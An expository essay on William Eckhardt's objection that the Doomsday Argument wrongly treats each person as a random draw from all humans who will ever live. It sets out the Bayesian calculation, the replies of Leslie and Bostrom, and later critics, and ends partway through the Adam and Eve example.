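# William Eckhardt's critique of random sampling in the Doomsday Argument

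## The Doomsday Argument and the assumption it rests on

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births. For people alive now, that rank is near 60 billion, the round figure used in the classic papers. This would be extraordinarily early if humanity lasts for millions of years and settles other planets, but unremarkable if humanity dies out within a few centuries. Defenders of the argument conclude that our rank is evidence for a small total number of humans, and so for an earlier end than we would otherwise expect.

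Most people who encounter the Doomsday Argument think something must be wrong with it, but they disagree about what. In 1993 William Eckhardt, a trader trained in mathematics, blamed a single premise, that each of us is in effect a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. He objected that nothing performs such a draw. How much of the argument fails if he is right depends on how the calculation uses the premise, so this section explains the calculation first.

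### Ten tickets or a thousand

Suppose a lottery organiser has two boxes, one holding ten tickets numbered 1 to 10 and the other a thousand tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. She tosses a fair coin to choose a box, mixes the tickets, pulls one out without looking and shows it to you. It is number 7. Which box did she use?

Before you saw the ticket, each box had a probability of 0.5, because of the coin. That is the prior: the probability of a hypothesis before you take a piece of evidence into account. Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. If she used the small box, ticket 7 had a chance of 1 in 10. If she used the large box, it had a chance of 1 in 1,000. Bayes' theorem combines these numbers into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once you have taken the evidence into account:

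P(small | 7) = P(7 | small) × P(small) / [P(7 | small) × P(small) + P(7 | large) × P(large)]

Substituting the numbers gives (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.0505, or about 0.99. Counting gives the same answer. If the organiser plays 2,000 times, about 1,000 games use the small box, and ticket 7 turns up in about 100 of them. The other 1,000 use the large box, and ticket 7 turns up about once. So about 100 of every 101 games in which you see a 7 use the small box.

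Drawing ticket 7 favors the small box because the 7 is a hundred times more probable if the box is small than if it is large, not because it is improbable if the box is large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996) makes this point in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, in reply to the worry that every ticket in a large box is improbable, so *any* number would seem to count against the large box. Ticket 612 is just as improbable as ticket 7 if the box is large, but drawing it would have ruled out the small box. Before the draw, you had a 0.495 chance of seeing a number above 10 and becoming certain of the large box, and a 0.505 chance of seeing a number up to 10 and moving to 0.99 for the small one. Weighted by those chances, the probability of the small box after the draw averages 0.5, the same as before the draw, as it should, so low numbers can raise that probability only because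 high numbers would lower it.

### From tickets to birth ranks

The same reasoning can be applied to humans instead of tickets. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live: 200 billion ("early doom") or 200 trillion ("late doom"), a thousand times as many. After considering wars, asteroids, epidemics and other risks, but not your birth rank, you might be fairly optimistic and assign a probability of 0.05 to early doom and 0.95 to late doom. You then take into account that your birth rank is 60 billion.

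Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, writes that if you are equally likely to have any of the N places in the order of births, your chance of having your particular place is 1/N.

| | Early doom | Late doom |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of humans, N | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood of rank 60 billion, 1/N | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
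| Prior × likelihood | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0475 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Posterior (each product divided by their sum) | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds on early doom are 1 to 19. Your birth rank is a thousand times more probable on early doom than on late doom, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, which raises the probability of early doom from 0.05 to about 0.98. The exact rank hardly matters. The fact that you are among the first 200 billion humans has a probability of 1 on early doom and 1/1,000 on late doom, which gives the same ratio.

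A critic who rejects the argument's shift toward early doom has to dispute the likelihoods. Bayes' theorem follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The priors are open to dispute, but as long as they give both hypotheses some probability, the calculation still raises the probability of early doom.

In the lottery, the probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 came from the organiser mixing the tickets and drawing one blind. For birth ranks, the corresponding probabilities are 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion, and they come only from the clause "if you are equally likely to have any of the N places". They cannot come from the fact that *somebody* was the 60 billionth human. That fact is certain on both hypotheses, which agree about everyone who has lived up to now and, as Monton points out, differ only about the long-term future. Evidence that is certain on both hypotheses cannot change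 their probabilities. The evidence therefore has to be the first-person fact that *I* have rank 60 billion, and the calculation needs random sampling to justify giving that fact a probability of 1/N. Without random sampling, the likelihoods have no agreed value. If they are equal, as a critic might argue, they cancel, and the probability of early doom stays at its prior value of 0.05.

Monton's variant makes this plainer by removing birth rank. Suppose you have no idea how many people came before you, but you know that you were alone in a certain house in Lexington, Kentucky, during one particular minute of April 2002. Exactly one person fits that description whether doom comes early or late. If you are a random draw from all humans, the chance that this person is you is again 1/N, and the posterior for early doom is again 0.98. An address and a time can therefore replace birth rank, but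 both versions of the argument assume that you are a random draw.

### What the argument does and does not claim

The figure of 0.98 is not a forecast. It comes from an example with two hypotheses and an invented prior, whereas a real person's beliefs about the human future are spread over many more than two totals. The general claim is that hypotheses with fewer humans gain probability at the expense of hypotheses with more. The size of the shift depends on the prior and on the gap between the totals. Someone who began with a probability of one in a million for early doom would finish at about one in a thousand, a large increase that still leaves late doom very likely. If late doom meant only 2 trillion humans, the odds would shift by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and the optimist with the 0.05 prior would finish at about 0.34.

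The argument also doesn't give a date, because it is about the number of births, not years. Bostrom considers a world population that levels off at 12 billion, with people living 80 years. That makes 150 million births a year, so the 140 billion births still to come under early doom would take a little over 900 years, and those under late doom about 1.3 million years. But if people came to live a hundred times as long and the population stayed the same, even early doom would be more than 90,000 years away. The point at which births end also need not be fixed in advance. John Leslie, the philosopher who has done the most to defend the argument, hopes that people who accept it will put more effort into reducing dangers such as nuclear weapons and asteroids, and so improve their odds.

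### Carter, Leslie and Gott

The idea came from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. He published on the wider question of how the conditions for our existence bias what we observe, but not on doomsday itself. Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) describe Leslie as building on Carter's "largely unpublished lectures", but Leslie had heard only rumours of the argument, from the physicist Frank Tipler, when he published it in 1989 in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. He later wrote a book and more than a dozen papers about it.

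The calculation with boxes and tickets is therefore Leslie's, and Carter might not have put it that way. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* tries to reconstruct a version from Carter's published work. In this version, you use your birth rank to update your beliefs about the underlying chance that a species like ours dies out early. With even odds at the start and the same two totals, the ticket version gives early doom a probability of 0.999. The reconstruction gives 0.86 if you regard all values of the underlying chance as equally plausible, and other figures if you don't. The shift toward early doom is smaller in the reconstruction, but it still depends on treating a low birth rank as improbable if the total number of humans is large.

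Leslie himself supported the sampling premise by arguing in 1990 that, without evidence to the contrary, one should "think of one's own position as fairly typical rather than highly untypical". If humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, someone alive in 1990 might be among the first 0.00001 per cent of people ever to live. If humanity dies out soon, that person's position is quite ordinary, because the population had grown so fast that up to about 30 per cent of all the people born so far were alive then. (This upper limit is generous. With 60 billion births and a little over 5 billion people alive in 1990, the share was about 9 per cent.) The principle sounds sensible, but it doesn't specify how typical one should assume one's position to be, or which group it should be typical of.

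J. Richard Gott, another astrophysicist, published a separate version in *Nature* in 1993. He assumed that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2002) reports that, with a past of 200,000 years, this means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott's method does not use a prior, which Bostrom regards as a crucial flaw. The dispute between Eckhardt and Leslie concerns the version that uses one.

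### Two wordings of the premise

Any claim that I am a random draw has to say what I am a draw *from*. The group in question is the reference class, and the answer to the sum depends on it. Let the class be all humans who will ever live, and the likelihoods are 1/N, as in the table. Let it be only the humans who have lived so far, and my chance of having rank 60 billion is 1 in 60 billion on both hypotheses, so the shift disappears. There are harder questions about the edges of the class, such as whether it takes in our evolutionary ancestors, or intelligent beings on other planets. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) Bostrom clears these away by stipulation: humans are the only observers, they have no evolutionary ancestors, they are all fully self-aware and they all live equally long. He can then state the likelihood as a clean formula. With R for the reasoner's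 birth rank and N for the total number of humans,

P(R = r | N = n) = 1/n, for every rank r from 1 to n.

In *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday*, Eckhardt (1997) calls the premise behind this formula the human randomness assumption. Under this assumption, one's birth rank is an equal-chance draw from the ranks of all humans who ever live. Bostrom calls the premise the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and writes that observers should "reason as if they were a random sample" from all the observers in their reference class.

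For the doomsday calculation the two come to the same thing, provided that the reference class is all humans. They are different kinds of statement, though. Eckhardt's wording describes a birth rank and how it is distributed, and one can ask whether the description is true. Bostrom's is an instruction about how to reason, and the words "as if" leave room for someone to follow it while agreeing that no draw ever took place. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument* Bostrom is explicit that the argument presupposes random sampling "only in a metaphorical sense". SSA also leaves the reference class open, where the human randomness assumption names it. A reader who slides from one wording to the other can easily think that Eckhardt has refuted something Bostrom never asserted, or that Bostrom has answered a question Eckhardt did not ask. (A further rule, the self-indication assumption or SIA, on which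 the mere fact that I exist favours hypotheses with more observers, is a separate matter and can cancel the doomsday shift.)

None of this vocabulary was established when Eckhardt first wrote. He had left graduate school in mathematics without finishing his doctorate to become a trader, and he published on philosophical questions from outside academia. "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument" appeared in the leading philosophy journal *Mind* in July 1993 (volume 102, number 407, pages 483–488). "Doom and Probabilities" (Leslie 1993), a reply defending the argument, immediately followed it on pages 489–491. Eckhardt returned to the subject in the 1997 paper and in *Paradoxes in Probability Theory*, a short book on seven paradoxes that Springer released in September 2012 with a copyright date of 2013.

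## Eckhardt's case: nothing draws us at random from all humans

Eckhardt objects to the likelihoods that turn a 0.05 chance of early doom into 0.98. He does not dispute Bayes' theorem, the priors or the estimate of 60 billion births. Nobody shuffles births and draws one blind, as the organiser does with lottery tickets. A person's rank depends on how many people were born before them, which depends on who had children and when. Eckhardt took this position in 1993 and kept to it in 1997 and 2013.

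### What happens if the likelihoods are equal

Write A_i for the hypothesis that i humans will live in all, and R for the evidence that my rank is r. Bayes' theorem gives

P(A_i | R) = P(R | A_i) × P(A_i) / Σ_j [P(R | A_j) × P(A_j)]

Totals below r drop out, because nobody can be the 60 billionth human in a population of 50 billion. Now suppose that P(R | A_i) is the same number, c, for every total of at least r. Then c multiplies every remaining term and cancels:

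P(A_i | R) = P(A_i) / Σ_{j ≥ r} P(A_j)

Anyone doing this calculation already knows that about 60 billion people have been born, so their prior should assign zero probability to smaller totals. The denominator is then 1, and the posterior equals the prior. For the optimist in the worked example, the calculation is 0.05c / (0.05c + 0.95c), which is 0.05, the same probability as before learning their birth rank.

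Random sampling replaces c with 1/i:

P(A_i | R) = (P(A_i) / i) / Σ_{j ≥ r} (P(A_j) / j)

Each total now loses weight in proportion to its size. Take any two totals that are large enough to include me, and the odds move towards the smaller one by the ratio between them, whatever the priors were. My rank enters the formula only as the point where the sum starts. A prior spread over three totals shows the effect:

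| Total number of humans | Prior | Posterior, equal likelihoods | Posterior, likelihoods of 1/i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 2 trillion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 200 trillion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Both posterior columns start from the same priors and birth rank and differ only in the assumption about sampling. This is why Eckhardt charged that the urn and lottery analogies beg the question. In a lottery we know the likelihood is 1/i because we know how the organiser picked the ticket. Someone who says that being born is like drawing a ticket has assumed that likelihood, and can't then offer the lottery as a reason to believe it.

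It doesn't follow that the likelihoods *are* equal, and a critic needs some reason to think they are. The obvious reason is that everything that settled my place in the order of births had happened by the time I was born, and all of it is the same whether doom comes early or late. Whether or not people one day settle other planets, my parents met when they did and the same number of people came before me. This seems to be me-or-nobody reasoning about a particular person's origins, and it has an awkward consequence for the chance that a person exists at all, but it does at least describe how people come to have their birth ranks.

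### Tokens that come out in order

Eckhardt contrasted the lottery with a machine he called the consecutive token dispenser. On each run it expels either 50 tokens (early doom) or 100 (late doom), numbered in order, at one a minute. Suppose you are watching and token 7 comes out. Franceschi (2002) explains in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* that a token 7 appears on every run, so its probability is 1 on both hypotheses and the priors don't change. You learn nothing about the length of the run until minute 51, when either another token comes out or the machine has stopped.

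Now suppose the machine finishes and someone draws one token at random from a bag containing all of them. If the token is number 7, the likelihood is 1/50 for the short run and 1/100 for the long run, so even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the short run. The tokens and the number drawn are the same as before, so the shift comes entirely from the random draw.

A defender of the Doomsday Argument can reply that seeing token 7 come out of the dispenser is like learning that *somebody* was the 60 billionth human, when the disputed evidence is that *I* was. So the dispenser example, as it stands, cannot prove that the likelihoods for a first-person fact are equal. It can show that a low number in a sequence isn't by itself evidence that the sequence is short, which the lottery comparison makes easy to forget.

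*A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi 2009), the published version of the earlier draft, traces the objection from Eckhardt's papers of 1993 and 1997 to George Sowers in 2002 and Elliott Sober in 2003. Sober stressed that nobody can point to a mechanism that assigns people to times at random. Sowers imagined an urn of blank balls. You take out one ball a minute, number it in order as it comes out, and stop after an arbitrary time with a ball marked 7. Both possible urns contain at least seven balls, so the 7 is not evidence for either. In one respect this is closer to human births than the lottery is, because nobody has a birth rank before being born, whereas lottery tickets are numbered before the draw.

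Franceschi thinks that the critics give too much weight to the fact that births come in order. His counterexample is a device holding either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls. It picks one at random, out of sight, then expels the balls in numerical order, one a second, stopping after the one it picked. If it stops at 5, there is strong reason to suspect that it holds only 10 balls, because the last ball's number was chosen at random even though the balls came out in order.

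He is right, and Eckhardt's case is better without the claim that order alone rules out randomness. But the device works only because it made a selection before the first ball came out. In the 2002 draft, Franceschi looks for something similar in human history, and his best suggestion is that God gathered the souls of all future humans and assigned each a rank by lot. He concedes that we have no evidence of this. Human births and the device look alike from outside, so we can't learn from the sequence of births whether a hidden draw took place. Anyone who defends the doomsday shift has to give a reason to believe in such a draw or explain why the reasoning is valid without one.

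### Random humans and random mammals

Eckhardt also objected that nobody can be a random human and a random mammal at once. A random human is certain to be human, while a random mammal is almost certain to be some other animal, such as a mouse. The two reference classes therefore give different probabilities that the same individual is human, and these can't both be right.

Starting with the mammals and then taking into account that I turned out to be human does not reconcile them. Among random mammals that happen to be human, every human rank is equally likely, as the Doomsday Argument requires, but the shift disappears. Suppose there will be a billion billion mammals in all (an invented figure), whether doom comes early or late. My chance of being human is then 1 in 5 million on early doom and 1 in 5,000 on late doom, because late doom has a thousand times as many humans. Being human therefore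 favours late doom by a factor of a thousand, while having a rank of 60 billion, given that I am human, favours early doom by the same factor. The two cancel, and the optimist is back at 0.05.

So the choice between humans and mammals can determine whether there is any doomsday shift. In a real lottery, we could settle the choice by checking which tickets were in the box, but nothing about my birth singles out either group as the one I was drawn from.

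Whether the Doomsday Argument's prediction comes true also depends on who counts as human. Suppose the last person with a human body is born a few centuries from now, and trillions of human brains housed in robots follow. If these beings don't count as human, the series of human births ended early, as the argument led us to expect. If they do, humanity had a very long future and we were among its first members. People could agree on every physical detail of what happened and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

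A person with a prior about the future of life on Earth might reasonably not care which label applies, but the calculation can't start until this is settled, because the number of beings in the group fixes the likelihoods. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes this complaint with a less exotic case. If our descendants colonise the galaxy only after they have started implanting computers in their brains, they may no longer belong to the reference class. The argument would then give us no reason to doubt that they will colonise it. Neal estimates that changing the reference class could easily alter the probabilities by a factor of ten.

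Neal also considers a class made up of intellectual communities instead of individuals, because many people have by now discussed the argument together. He finds that the same style of reasoning then makes it *more* likely that we will colonise the galaxy. A defender would have to exclude this class, and Neal sees no evident justification for doing so. This objection goes further than the one about robots, because changing the unit of counting reverses the conclusion, while an unclear boundary might only make it vague.

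### Who applies the argument, and when

Eckhardt had another reason to doubt that the people who apply the argument to themselves are a random sample. They can apply it only after somebody has invented it, and inventions don't occur at random times. This one needed probability theory, a rough count of past births and probably some worry about human extinction. Nobody with a birth rank of 5 billion could have combined these. The argument became available in the late twentieth century, so that is when people first worked through it.

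Suppose teachers tell every child, in the week of their tenth birthday, that their age is a random draw from the years of their life. By that reasoning, each child should think it more likely that they will die young, because ten is a low number. But every child who reaches ten hears the lesson at that age, whether they will die at thirty or at ninety. Their age is set by the timing of the lesson, so it carries no information about how long they will live.

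This objection is weaker than the one about likelihoods. It works well for the first people to use the Doomsday Argument, whose birth ranks are bound to be close to its inventor's. But if people go on discussing the argument for thousands of years, most of its users will have much higher ranks than ours. A defender could then take everyone who ever uses the argument as the reference class and conclude that we are strikingly early among them. To answer this, Eckhardt has to deny that we are a random draw from the argument's users as well, and for this he needs his original objection.

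### Ranks that depend on people not yet born

The human randomness assumption also has a problem with people who haven't been born. In 1997 Eckhardt asked how the selection of a random rank could "give the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population". A fair draw from a box requires all the tickets to be in it, but most of the humans in late doom don't exist yet, and whether they ever will may depend on things that haven't happened.

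His example is a catastrophe averted in 2050. Suppose humanity would have at most 200 billion births if the catastrophe happened, but will have 200 trillion if people prevent it. If my birth rank is an equal-chance draw from everyone who ever lives, my chance of being among the first 200 billion was 1 if the catastrophe happens and 1 in 1,000 if people prevent it. But I was born decades before 2050, so preventing the catastrophe would have to make my earlier birth date a thousand times less probable. This would be retrocausality, an influence of later events on earlier ones, and nothing we know about births suggests that it affects them.

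Franceschi illustrates the worry with an urn that starts with 10 balls. If a coin has landed heads, someone will later add another 990. You draw a ball before then and get number 5. The likelihood of that is 1 in 10 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of an eventual total of 10 stays at one half. The draw is properly random but produces no doomsday shift, because it could reach only the balls that were already there. So even if something did assign birth ranks at random, the argument would fail unless that process took account of future people.

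In the 2002 draft, Franceschi offered a partial counterexample in which a random process begins before the number of balls is settled. A device expels balls in order, and at each one a random generator decides whether it stops there. Partway through, a coin toss determines whether the urn will hold 10 balls or 1,000; until then, the generator works as if there were 1,000. Suppose the toss comes just before ball 4. If the device reaches the toss and then stops at ball 5, the chance of stopping there was 1 in 7 with the small urn and 1 in 997 with the large one, which is strong evidence for the small urn. If it stops at ball 2, the chance was 1 in 1,000 whichever total the toss would have produced, so the probabilities of the two totals don't shift.

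So the example seems to support Eckhardt's case more than it weakens it. The number on the last ball is evidence about the toss only if the device stops after the toss. If the events of 2050 will determine how many humans there are, everyone alive today is in the position of ball 2.

How much this matters depends on whether the total number of humans is still open. Franceschi notes that Leslie himself accepts that the Doomsday Argument is considerably weaker if the total is open. If the present state of the world already determines the total, a process at work today could in principle be sensitive to it without any influence from the future, since the process and the total would both have causes in the past. Eckhardt could still object that nobody has found such a process, but not that it would have to work backwards in time.

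Neal describes a case that raises a related difficulty without appealing to causes. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid that will certainly kill everyone. You now know roughly how many humans will be born after you, but you are unsure how many lived in prehistory. By the logic of the Doomsday Argument, a position so near the end is more probable if fewer humans ever lived. If totals of 60 billion and 120 billion were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the smaller one rises to two thirds. The asteroid sighting would then be evidence about the population of the Stone Age. A defender of the argument could accept this, but most people would expect archaeologists to be able to ignore the asteroid.

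### The simulation argument

In *Paradoxes in Probability Theory*, Eckhardt extends the critique to Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argued in 2003 that either almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become capable of running detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of those that do choose to run many, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. To support the last possibility, he reasons that if 999 in every 1,000 people with experiences like ours are simulated, we should give a probability of 0.999 to being simulated too. Eckhardt objects that this step from a proportion to a probability treats us as random members of a population from which nothing has drawn us. But Bostrom's step relies on a weaker assumption than the Doomsday Argument does. He asks for equal credence only among people who cannot tell from their experiences which of them they are, whereas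 the Doomsday Argument requires us to treat a rank we already know as if it might have been any other. One could therefore accept Bostrom's step and still agree with Eckhardt about the Doomsday Argument.

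## The reply of Leslie and Bostrom: random sampling as a rule for setting credence

Leslie and Bostrom treat random sampling as a rule for setting credence, the degree of confidence a reasonable person has in a claim. Neither believes that anything physically drew us from all the humans who will ever live, and they reply to Eckhardt that the Doomsday Argument doesn't need such a draw.

### Emeralds in two centuries

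Leslie answered Eckhardt in the same issue of *Mind*. In his best-known case for treating people from different centuries as a single group, an experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You receive an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which of the two centuries you are in. Leslie asks which one you should bet on.

If every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, and the numbers reverse if they all bet on the earlier one. You should therefore bet on the later century, with a credence of 5,000/5,003, or about 0.9994. The bet is sensible even though nobody mixed the recipients together and drew you out, and even though, if you are one of the three, the other 5,000 haven't been born yet. So the fact that future people are not yet alive doesn't, by itself, stop you from reasoning as if you might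 be one of them.

Eckhardt denies having made the objection that the emerald case answers. He had asked how a random draw could give weight to people who don't exist yet, and the emerald case has no draw. It also differs from our situation. The recipient knows that there are 5,003 recipients and is trying to work out which century she is in, whereas a user of the Doomsday Argument knows roughly what her birth rank is and is trying to estimate how many people there will ever be.

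Another of Leslie's cases comes closer, because the people in it know something about themselves. A plan calls for rearing three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are female, but not which sex was assigned the large batch. If everyone bets that the large batch shares their own sex, five thousand win and three lose. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), uses this case against Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who had objected that our DNA gives us a nearly fixed position in the order of births. A woman in the experiment could similarly say that her genes made her female, so she would have found herself female whatever the size of the female batch. But her sex is still good evidence about the batches, because if everyone ignored that evidence and bet at random, only about half would win.

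That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a known cause makes a birth rank useless as evidence, but it doesn't justify the doomsday shift. In Leslie's case there are 5,000 women if one hypothesis is true and three if the other is, so many more people are in the reasoner's position if the hypothesis she bets on is true. In the Doomsday Argument, exactly one person has a birth rank of 60 billion, whether doom comes early or late.

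### What a prisoner should believe

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are in one of the cells and can't see its outside. It seems you should have a credence of 0.9 that your cell is blue, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety will win. Your credence should be the same whether someone assigned the cells by lot or the laws of physics determined who would be in each cell, provided you can't work out which cell you are in.

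This is SSA at its most plausible. Put as a formula, with Cr for credence, it is

Cr(I have property P | a fraction p of the observers in my reference class have P) = p.

Nothing in the formula refers to a physical process. As Bostrom puts it, we don't need to assume a time-travelling stork that was equally likely to deliver us anywhere in history. He goes further in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001), doubting that there is any well-defined objective chance of *my* having a particular rank. Any such chance would presumably change as events unfolded and reach 1 for a single rank by the time I was born. Eckhardt could agree with all of these points.

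SSA also has a use in science. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible observation, including mistaken ones, is made by somebody. Then even a theory with the wrong value for the gravitational constant implies that some observers will get the measurements we got. If our evidence were only that *somebody* got them, we could never reject the theory. Under SSA, physicists can take the likelihood of *our* getting them to be the fraction of observers who would get them if the theory were true. A critic who rejects SSA outright needs another way to test theories of this kind.

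Unlike the prisoner in the dungeon, who doesn't know her cell, we know our approximate birth rank. Bostrom accepts that if SSA stopped applying once people knew their position, it would be "fairly toothless" and wouldn't support the Doomsday Argument. He therefore adds a case called the Incubator. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine stops, and if it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. You later wake up in a cell, knowing how the experiment works but not your cell number.

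Bostrom's answer is that you should start with a credence of one half in tails. If the coin landed tails, you must be in cell 1; if it landed heads, you have a 1 in 100 chance of being there. Now you step outside and see that your cell is number 1. By Bayes' theorem,

P(tails | cell 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 0.99.

This is a small-scale version of the doomsday calculation. Bostrom defends it by pointing out that a ball drawn from an urn is still a random sample after you look at its number. If it weren't, you could never learn anything about the urn from the ball.

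To connect this with our own case, he imagines that you have amnesia and have forgotten your birth rank. A reliable person tells you that the total number of humans, N, will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. For each possible total, you would give each rank a credence of 1/N. If you then learned that your rank was above 200 billion, you would be certain of late doom. Learning that it is 200 billion or lower must therefore raise your credence in early doom; otherwise your original credence in early doom was too high. Once you relearn that your rank is 60 billion, you have the same evidence as someone who never forgot it. Bostrom concludes that you should both have the same beliefs, because the order in which you learn things shouldn't matter.

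This argument answers Eckhardt's objection better than the rest of the defence does, because it derives the 1/N from ignorance instead of from a random draw. It still depends on what the amnesiac should believe before she relearns her rank. If her existence alone already favours late doom, as it does under SIA, the later shift towards early doom may only return her to her original credence.

Counting repeated runs also raises a problem. Suppose someone runs the Incubator 1,000 times, with about 500 tails and 500 heads. Every run puts a person in cell 1, so 1,000 people discover that they are in cell 1, and only about half of them are in a tails run. If they follow the calculation above and bet on tails at long odds, they will lose heavily. In the lottery with two boxes, counting repeated games gave the same answer as Bayes' theorem because ticket 7 came up much less often when the organiser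 used the large box, whereas the Incubator fills cell 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Bostrom can answer that SSA doesn't support those bets. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, he insists that anyone applying SSA must count everyone in the reference class. He supposes we know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each, and that ours is one of the two million. Being human then favours late doom as strongly as a low birth rank favours early doom, as in the case of the random mammals, so there is no doomsday shift. Likewise, a prisoner who knows that hers is one of 1,000 runs should give tails a credence of about one half.

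This makes SSA consistent with the betting record, but it also means that a prisoner in cell 1 should be 99 per cent confident of tails if hers is the only dungeon and 50 per cent confident if there are many others, although the coin is equally fair in both cases. Repeated trials could never show the 99 per cent to be correct, because SSA no longer gives that answer once the other trials exist.

### Evidence that doesn't cause anything

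Eckhardt objected that random sampling requires retrocausality, because averting a catastrophe in 2050 would have to make my earlier birth date less probable. This would be a serious problem if birth ranks came from a physical draw over everyone who will ever live. But Bostrom takes the changing probabilities to be credences, which can change without events in 2050 affecting the past. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain, but it doesn't cause it. Likewise, he says, my birth rank could be a reason to expect early doom without influencing it.

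I think one thing can be evidence for another without influencing it, as Bostrom needs, but the barometer isn't an ideal example for him. We trust barometers because low air pressure both moves the needle and tends to bring rain. Nobody has identified a similar common cause for birth ranks and human extinction. The dungeon is a better comparison, since a prisoner's credence of 0.9 doesn't require any causal link between her and the paint. But she has that credence because she can't tell which cell she is in. So Bostrom can answer the claim that SSA requires backward causation, but he still has to explain why a person who knows her rank should keep using likelihoods suited to someone who doesn't.

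### Later critics who wanted a real draw

George Sowers argued in 2002 that a sample is random only if every result is equally probable when it is taken, and that nobody alive now could have the birth rank of someone born a thousand years from now. Bostrom replied with another version of the Incubator thought experiment, in which a machine creates ten people if a coin lands tails and a hundred if it lands heads, one a day in consecutive cells. Each person learns their cell number at noon and dies that night. The day determines the cell, just as our date of birth determines our rank, but in the morning nobody knows what day it is. Bostrom sees no reason for them to set their credences differently from people created all at once. That seems right for the mornings, but our own situation is more like the afternoon, when people know their cell number.

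Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book for the London Review of Books in 1999, objected that the argument needs me to be both a random human and someone who would exist even if doom came early. Suppose an urn holds either all the balls from 1 to 100 or only ten of them, with every set of ten equally likely. Drawing ball 3 is no evidence that the urn holds ten balls, because if it did, there was only a 1 in 10 chance that ball 3 would be among them. Similarly, if I could have been any of the 200 trillion people who would live if doom came late, I might not have existed if doom came early. My existence would be guaranteed in both cases only if I was certain to be among the first 200 billion people, and then my rank would not be random. Bostrom replies that SSA applies only to observers who actually exist, since merely possible people cannot ask what they are a sample of. Whether one's existence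 is itself evidence for a larger population is then a separate question.

Elliott Sober also wanted a real chance process. Leslie had defended urn analogies by noting their use for car accidents and for an arrow that hits someone on an island. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), Sober accepts these examples because drivers and archers have tendencies that an urn can represent, but he sees nothing with a tendency to assign people to times. He also argues that sampling assumptions have testable consequences. If a person's place in the history of an organisation were a random draw, then among equally old organisations that still exist, those the person joined earlier in life should tend to close sooner. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult, and he doubts that this makes the Numismatic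 Association likely to close sooner.

Sober applies similar tests to Gott's version. For a repressive regime that has lasted 50 years, Gott's assumption gives a 1 in 40 chance of collapse within 1.3 years and a 1 in 40 chance of lasting more than 1,950 years longer. Sober bets that far fewer last that long. He also doubts that one in 40 border barriers like the Berlin Wall would stand for more than 312 years after reaching the age of eight. Gott's assumption also implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones, but the biologist Leigh Van Valen found evidence that the extinction risk of a genus or family doesn't depend on its age. Broadway shows may be an exception. Of the 44 that were running when Gott published in 1993, 38 had closed by the start of 2002. The publication date fell in the first half of the run for 20 of those 38 and in the second half for 18, much as random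 sampling would predict.

Apart from Van Valen's evidence and the Broadway figures, these tests mostly appeal to what we would expect to find. They count more against Gott, who ignores prior information, than against Leslie, who asks people to start from it. Bostrom's requirement to count everyone in the reference class also suggests an answer to the test with organisations. We know there are many organisations, some short-lived and some long-lived, so SSA needn't predict Sober's correlation. But the same answer defended SSA against the repeated Incubators, and here too it means that observed frequencies cannot support the doomsday shift.

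### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom has done as much as any critic to show how strange SSA can be. In one of his stories, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Ordinary evidence gives Eve an even chance of becoming pregnant. A serpent points out that if she does, she and Adam will have been the first two of billions of people, which is very improbable under SSA. If there would be two billion people in all, the probability of being among the first two is 1 in a billion. Eve's updated probability of pregnancy is then also about 1 in a billion, however much she knows about human reproduction.

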